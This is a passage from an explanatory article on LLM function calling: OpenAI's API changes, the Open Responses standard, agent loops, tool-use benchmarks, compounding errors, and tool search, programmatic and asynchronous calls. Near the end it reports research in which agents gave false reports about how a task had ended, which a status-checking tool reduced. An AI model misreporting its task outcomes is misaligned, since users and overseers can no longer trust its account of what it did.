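Anyone who builds a server can run the project's acceptance tests against it. Willison, who planned to write a client library in Python, noted that there was no equivalent test suite for checking whether a client handled every detail correctly.

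### Tool calls leave Chat Completions

On 5 March 2026, seven weeks after the Open Responses announcement, OpenAI also began to restrict tool calls in the old format. Starting with GPT-5.4, released that day, Chat Completions accepted tool calls only with reasoning turned off. The current migration guide mistakenly states that tool calls fail when reasoning is set to `none`. A March 2026 copy of OpenAI's guide lists `none` as the only setting that works, and the rules for GPT-6 Sol and Luna agree with that version.

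OpenAI went further with several of the GPT-6 models:

| Model | Release in 2026 | Tool calls in Chat Completions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March | Only with reasoning off |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | No |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Only with reasoning off |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 29 September | No |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 26 October | No |

Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol can't turn reasoning off, so the rule from March would have excluded them anyway. GPT-6.1 Terra can turn it off, but OpenAI still requires the Responses API for its tool calls, so lost reasoning can't be the whole explanation for the restriction. OpenAI may not want to maintain tool calls in two formats, though that is a guess.

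GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol came out on 17 November, according to endoflife.date, a site that tracks software releases. The summary of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2* describes what the models bring to the Responses API, the coding agent Codex and ChatGPT Work, but doesn't mention Chat Completions. The restriction probably continues, but the summary doesn't confirm this, so a developer with older code should test a tool call before switching.

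The coding tool Codeep was written for the old format, and Chat Completions was the only OpenAI interface it supported. In version 3.5.0, Astra couldn't call tools, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna could call them only without reasoning. Codeep's *v3.6.0* (2026), released on 26 September, moved its agent to the Responses API. The developers had to pass reasoning back to the model between tool calls and raise the output limit to at least 32,000 tokens, because reasoning counts towards it. They also kept a setting that returns the agent to the old interface.

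Codeep's fix doesn't cover users who connect through a proxy, such as LiteLLM. They stay on Chat Completions, where Astra still can't call tools, because they use a changed address. Being able to change the address was what had made this older format so convenient.

Chat Completions remains available, and OpenAI still supports it for requests without tools. In March 2025, OpenAI announced that it planned to retire the Assistants API. It shut the API down on 26 August 2026, which gave developers about 17 months to move.

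The older format, Chat Completions, is still the sensible choice for some developers. APIYI advises customers that they may want to stay on it if they call several vendors through the same code, because its service offers Claude and Gemini only in that format. Other companies have moved towards the newer Responses API. Concentrate labels its Chat Completions endpoint a beta and recommends Responses for production, and Amazon's cloud service Bedrock has offered OpenAI's models through a compatible Responses endpoint since June 2026.

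### Does an open standard favour OpenAI?

The main argument for Open Responses is that it saves developers work. InfoQ's *Open Responses Specification Enables Unified Agentic LLM Workflows* quotes Rituraj Pramanik, who found it "slightly ironic, but practical" to build an open standard on OpenAI's API. Pramanik saw the time developers lose joining different schemas together as the bigger problem. Customers, including OpenAI's, can also switch providers more easily if competitors accept the same requests.

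The objection is that a standard drawn from one vendor's product gives that vendor a head start. When the specification appeared, OpenAI's software already fitted most of it, while Anthropic and Google would have to translate or rebuild theirs. OpenAI can also add a feature to its own API first and leave others to catch up. Under the specification, the technical committee should consider features once they are widely adopted among leading models, which formally limits OpenAI's control. Chat Completions is a reason for caution, though. Other companies had treated that format as a common standard for years and had no say when OpenAI stopped accepting tool calls in it for its newest models, although their own copies of the format continued to work.

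How much a shared format helps an application switch providers depends on which features it uses. An application that defines its own functions and resends the full conversation each time should be fairly easy to move. One that relies on OpenAI's file search or on conversations stored with OpenAI is harder to move, because another provider has neither the tool nor the data. Open Responses also lets each provider encrypt its models' reasoning in its own way, so a second provider presumably can't read it. The specification therefore helps most with function calls, which were already the most similar part of the competing APIs.

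OpenAI's format also has a rival in Anthropic's. Around the time Open Responses appeared, Ollama announced compatibility with Anthropic's API, which lets people use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with models on their own computers. Sam Witteveen, an AI developer and teacher quoted by InfoQ, predicted that the Chinese developers of Qwen, Kimi and DeepSeek would train their models to work with both formats.

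No recognised standards body has approved either one. The proposal by Chen and colleagues, two of them at Red Hat and one at Verizon, is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). It describes the Responses API as a "de facto standard" and adds optional headers for routing requests between providers. Chen and colleagues intended it as an informational document, so it would not be an IETF standard even if published. The March 2026 revision expired on 15 September. Even the draft's own examples still use parts of the older Chat Completions format. They send requests to the Responses address, but with the Chat Completions field `messages`, and the replies come back under `choices`, also from Chat Completions.

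## What tool calls did for agents, and where agents still fail

An agent comes from repeating the exchange of call and result. Suppose a user asks an assistant to move a picnic to the first dry day of the week. The model calls `get_forecast` and reads in the result that Thursday is dry. It then calls `find_event` to get the picnic's identifier, and `move_event` with that identifier and the new date. Nobody programmed this sequence. The model chose each call after reading the previous result, and the program around it can be very short:

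```python
while True:
    reply = ask_model(conversation, tools)
    conversation += reply.items
    if not reply.calls:
        return reply.text
    for call in reply.calls:
        conversation.append(run(call))
```

The loop stops when the model replies without a tool call. Developers usually also limit the number of rounds so that a stuck model doesn't keep costing money.

ReAct agents already ran a loop like this in 2022, but the program had to search the model's prose for the next action. With a typed call, it receives a function name and arguments of known types. The program can log each call, which makes it easier to find the step where a run went wrong. It can also check a call before running it. For example, a few lines of code can restrict `move_event` to the user's own calendar. If a call breaks that rule, the program returns a refusal as the tool result, and the model can try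 something else.

Typed calls also helped the companies that train models. A program can often check whether a call is right, so developers could test and train tool use at scale. OpenAI now reports tool-use scores separately from scores on coding and academic questions. In March 2026, it reported in *Introducing GPT-5.4* that the model scored 54.6% on Toolathlon, compared with about 46% for GPT-5.2. A typical Toolathlon task is to collect students' assignments from emails, grade them and enter the results in a spreadsheet.

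### From single calls to whole conversations

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a widely used test, started with single requests. A model receives a question and some tool definitions, and a program either compares the structure of the model's call with a reference answer or runs the call. According to *Beyond Function Calling* (Tian, Shi and colleagues, 2026), the first two versions included parallel calls but only one turn of conversation, and the third added tasks that take several turns.

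τ-bench moved further from the individual call. It puts the agent in a customer-service job, with a simulated customer, a set of company policies and a database. The test grades the final state of the database, so the agent may take any route, but a refund for the wrong order counts as a failure even if every call was valid. In its successor, τ²-bench, the simulated customer can also take actions, such as changing a setting on a phone.

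GPT-5.2 scored 98.7% on the telecom part of τ²-bench, and GPT-5.4 scored 98.9% in March 2026. These scores leave almost no room to measure further progress, but they show that a good model can handle a long exchange with a customer when the tools work as documented.

### How small errors add up

If each call succeeds with probability p, and the calls are independent, the chance that all n of them succeed is pⁿ. This falls quickly:

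| Success rate per call | All 10 calls succeed | All 50 calls succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 93% | 48% | 3% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

The first row uses 93%, the score of OpenAI's 2024 model on complex schemas before constrained decoding raised it to 100%. Strict mode therefore removes one source of compounding errors, but the model can still choose the wrong tool or the wrong value.

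Real calls aren't independent, which can lower accuracy further. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (Noorain, Mohanty et al., 2026) tested models on chains in which each call used the number that the previous tool returned. Whether that number was even or odd determined which tool the model had to use next. On chains of six calls, Llama 3.1 8B got 57% of calls right when given a correct history, but 18% when it worked from its own history. Accuracy for another small model, ALLaM 2 7B, fell from 48% to 15%. The larger Qwen3.6 27B made no errors in 298 steps.

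Some of that collapse came from the scoring. After a mistake, the model could no longer reach the expected numbers, because they depended on constants hidden inside the tools. None of the 869 calls made after a mistake matched the reference. Noorain and colleagues rescored the two small models, accepting any call that correctly continued from the number the model had. By this measure, an earlier mistake lowered accuracy by 15% for Llama and 32% for ALLaM, with wide margins of error. Tests that compare each step with a fixed reference can therefore miss an agent's ability to recover.

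Recovering from errors matters a great deal in long tasks. When a call fails, for example because a field is misspelled, the error message comes back as a tool result, so the model can read it, correct the call and continue. If an agent with a 99% success rate per call repairs half of its errors, its effective rate is 99.5%, and its chance of getting through fifty calls rises from 61% to 78%. But the agent has to notice an error before it can repair it, and a call with the wrong date usually returns a normal result.

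### Valid calls that do the wrong thing

*Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) tested whether schemas and better error messages help an agent avoid errors and recover from them. The researchers gave a model eight software-debugging tasks, with logs, metrics and configuration files to inspect, and a limit of 3, 5, 8 or 12 steps. One version described the tools in prose, another used JSON Schema, and a third used the same schemas with error messages that named the faulty field. The researchers generated the prose and the schemas from the same source so that all three versions contained the same rules.

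When the tools were described in prose, the model made an average of 5.39 invalid calls per run. A schema reduced this to 3.72, and detailed error messages didn't lower it further. Valid calls that did nothing useful rose from 0.93 to 3.03 per run, so the model had mostly replaced invalid calls with useless ones. It didn't complete a single task in any version.

The experiment can't show whether schemas help agents finish their work, because every score was zero. The model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, has half a billion parameters and is far weaker than the models that run agents today. The experiment does cleanly measure how a schema affects the form of such a weak model's calls.

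Li (2026), in *When JSON Is Not Enough*, looked at a single step with somewhat stronger models. Li's test, OrderBench, contains 300 restaurant orders from a small menu. The model has to turn each one into a JSON object, reject it if it conflicts with an allergy, or ask for clarification if the restaurant can't provide what the customer wants. Li ran each order twice, once with the schema in the prompt and once with the provider's strict schema mode as well. In strict mode, every reply from all four models matched the schema:

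| Model | Correct, schema in prompt | Correct, strict mode | Unsafe or impossible orders accepted, strict mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 83.0% | 81.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 31.3% | 30.7% | 14.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.7% | 36.0% | 8.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.0% | 2.0% | 41.7% |

When a customer wanted two vegan bowls, only one with avocado, Qwen3 put avocado in both. Gemma accepted satay noodles for someone with a peanut allergy. The objects the models produced had the right fields and types, so schema validation could not catch these mistakes.

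The marking was so strict that leaving out a default size was enough to fail an order. This matters most for gpt-oss-120b, which correctly chose whether to accept, reject or ask in 98.7% of cases. Most of its failures were wrong details, which are less serious than the peanuts, though a restaurant would still want to avoid them.

All four models are open, and OpenAI had already released GPT-5.5 when Li's paper appeared in May 2026, so the table is a poor guide to how often a leading model gets an order wrong today. But Li's advice applies to any model. Before placing an order, the program should check it against the menu and the customer's allergies, and ask the customer about anything that doesn't fit.

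### When the tools themselves go wrong

In the experiments so far, the tools worked. Tian and colleagues built ToolBench-X to test what happens when they don't. It has 1,106 tasks, most of which need four tools, and each task includes one of five kinds of fault:

- The tool no longer matches its documentation, for example because a field has a new name.
- Faulty software between the agent and the tool drops or changes an argument.
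- The tool times out or crashes.
- The result arrives in an unexpected format.
- Two sources are incomplete or disagree.

Every task still has at least one route to the right answer, such as trying again, using another tool or checking a second source.

ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite did best of the twelve models with 51.3%, followed by GPT-5.4 with 45.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 41.0%, and Kimi K2.6 came last with 21.2%. Tian and colleagues retested five of the models on a sample of 200 tasks with the faults removed, and their scores rose by roughly 35 to 50 points, so most of the difficulty came from the tools rather than the tasks.

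The models handled odd formats best, averaging 58%, and damaged arguments worst, averaging 26%. The low score on damaged arguments probably reflects how hard it is to notice a fault introduced after the model makes its call. Tian and colleagues take this result as a sign that models are worse at writing correct calls than at interpreting results, but that doesn't quite follow, because they define this fault as software damaging a correct call.

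After a first failed call, every model most often tried the same tool again. Retrying makes sense after a timeout but doesn't help when a field has been renamed. When the researchers gave agents that had failed a task ten more rounds, scores rose by 3.5 to 11.5 points. A short explanation of the fault raised them by 25.5 to 35.5 points. GPT-5.4 mini, for example, reached 84% with the explanation and 52% with only the extra rounds.

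The models could evidently work around most faults once they knew what was wrong. But they got the explanation only after the test had marked the task as failed, and a deployed agent has no such test. The experiment shows how much a better diagnosis would help, but not how an agent could get one.

These scores also predate OpenAI's GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models, which may do much better, especially if the company has trained them on faulty tools.

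### Are JSON calls a poor way to act?

Some researchers object to the format itself. A model that makes one JSON call at a time has to receive every tool definition in advance, wait for each result and read all of it, even if the next step needs only one number. A programmer would write a loop instead. The 2024 CodeAct paper, *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*, made an early case for letting models do the same. Its agents acted by writing Python, so a single action could call several tools and pass values between them.

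*Callability Is Not Operability* (Wang, 2026) cites Anthropic's estimate that the tool definitions from a typical set of MCP servers take up about 55,000 tokens before the agent does anything. Anthropic also found that models choose tools less well as the number of visible tools grows. Model providers have responded with three additions to function calling.

#### Tool search

OpenAI introduced tool search on 5 March 2026, together with GPT-5.4. The developer marks rarely used tool definitions to be loaded later and can group them under headings such as `billing` or `shipping`. The model starts with a short list of what is available. When it needs a refund function, it runs a search, which adds the full definition to the end of the conversation. The model then makes an ordinary function call. Because the beginning of the prompt stays the same, the server can still reuse its cached copy.

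In OpenAI's test on 250 tasks with 36 MCP servers connected, tool search cut total token use by 47% with no change in accuracy. Anthropic had released its own version in November 2025. According to *Advanced Tool Use on the Claude Developer Platform*, a set of notes on that release, Anthropic's version cut token use by 85% and raised Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 49% to 74%. The tests were different, so the figures don't show which version is better.

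#### Programmatic tool calling

The closest reply to the CodeAct argument is programmatic tool calling, in which the model writes a program that calls the tools. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* describes how Claude's code runs in a container and can filter data before any of it reaches the model. Its Chinese edition, *编程式工具调用*, gives the example of checking whether 20 employees have kept to their budgets. With direct calls, this can take 20 round trips and bring thousands of expense items into the conversation. A script can look up all 20 employees and return only the names of those who overspent.

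Adding this feature improved Anthropic's results on web research tests by an average of 11% and cut input tokens by 24%. According to the November release notes, token use fell by 37% on complex tasks.

OpenAI added its version on 9 July 2026 with GPT-5.6. In an example from OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling*, adapted here, the model writes JavaScript to compare a product's stock with demand:

```javascript
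const product = { sku: "sku_123" };
const [inStock, wanted] = await Promise.all([
  tools.get_inventory(product),
  tools.get_demand(product)
]);
const missing = wanted.requested_units - inStock.available_units;
text(JSON.stringify({ shortage: Math.max(missing, 0) }));
```

OpenAI runs this code on its own servers, in an isolated environment with no direct network access. When the code calls the two tools, it pauses, and the developer's application receives two ordinary function calls, each labeled with the program it came from. The application looks up the figures, 42 in stock and 31 requested, and sends them back with the same labels. The program then resumes and outputs a shortage of 0, and the model has to read only that output.

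The code produces JSON calls, so the application can still log, check or refuse each one. OpenAI recommends direct calls when one call is enough, when the model needs to think about each result, or when a person has to approve the action. In its guide, OpenAI gives no figure for the savings and advises developers to compare both methods on their own tasks.

#### Asynchronous calls

Normally the model stops after a function call until the result arrives. Since 3 September 2026, developers using GPT-6 Astra and later models have been able to mark a tool as asynchronous, which lets the model continue without waiting. In an example from OpenAI's *Async tool calling*, a user asks for the weather in Paris and for three things to pack on any city trip. The model requests the weather and answers the packing question immediately. The application sends the weather in a later request, with the original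 call's identifier.

OpenAI suggests that developers define a second function that lets the model wait for particular jobs when its next step depends on their results. A model comparing two prices could start both lookups, do something else, and then wait for both. The same method works for questions to the user, so an agent can ask who a report is for and gather facts until the user answers.

Asynchronous calls mainly save time, but OpenAI's guide includes no measurements. Google offers them too, and Google Cloud's *Asynchronous function calling with Gemini Live API* describes a voice assistant that keeps talking while a `book_ticket` function runs.

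### How much of the progress came from the interface?

A better model seems to matter far more than a stricter format for choosing the right action. In OrderBench's strict mode, the share of correct orders ranged from 2.0% to 81.3% depending on the model, while turning strict mode on for the same model never changed the share by more than 4.3 points. On ToolBench-X, where all the models had the same tools and faults, scores ranged from 21.2% to 51.3%.

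Wang instead kept the model and the task fixed and changed the interface. Suppose an agent places an order and the server accepts it, but the reply gets lost and the agent receives only a timeout. If the agent tries again, it may order twice, and if it doesn't, there may be no order. A stronger model can't resolve this by reasoning, because the timeout looks the same whether or not the order went through. The tool can resolve it by offering a way to check the order's status, or by detecting and ignoring repeated requests.

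Wang tested such changes on models from three families. Tools that gave more information about their effects, or made repeated requests safe, reduced duplicate actions by 56.9 percentage points. Letting the agent check the outcome reduced false reports about how a task had ended by 27.8 points, although the reduction varied a lot between models. Letting the agent resume a job interrupted by a broken connection raised recovery by 100 points.

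That last figure partly reflects the test's design, since an agent with no way to resume a job will fail whenever the test interrupts one. Wang chose failures that the improved tools could address, so the results show how much an interface can matter when such a failure occurs, but not how often one occurs in ordinary use. The results also concern information that JSON Schema doesn't supply. For example, a function definition can list every field of an order but omit whether it is safe to send the order twice.

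None of these experiments can separate the effects of better models and typed calls on agents' progress since 2023. That would require running old and new models on the same long tasks, with both free-text actions and typed calls. Even then, the two effects would be hard to tell apart, because companies trained the newer models on typed calls, and part of their apparent improvement comes from practice with the interface.
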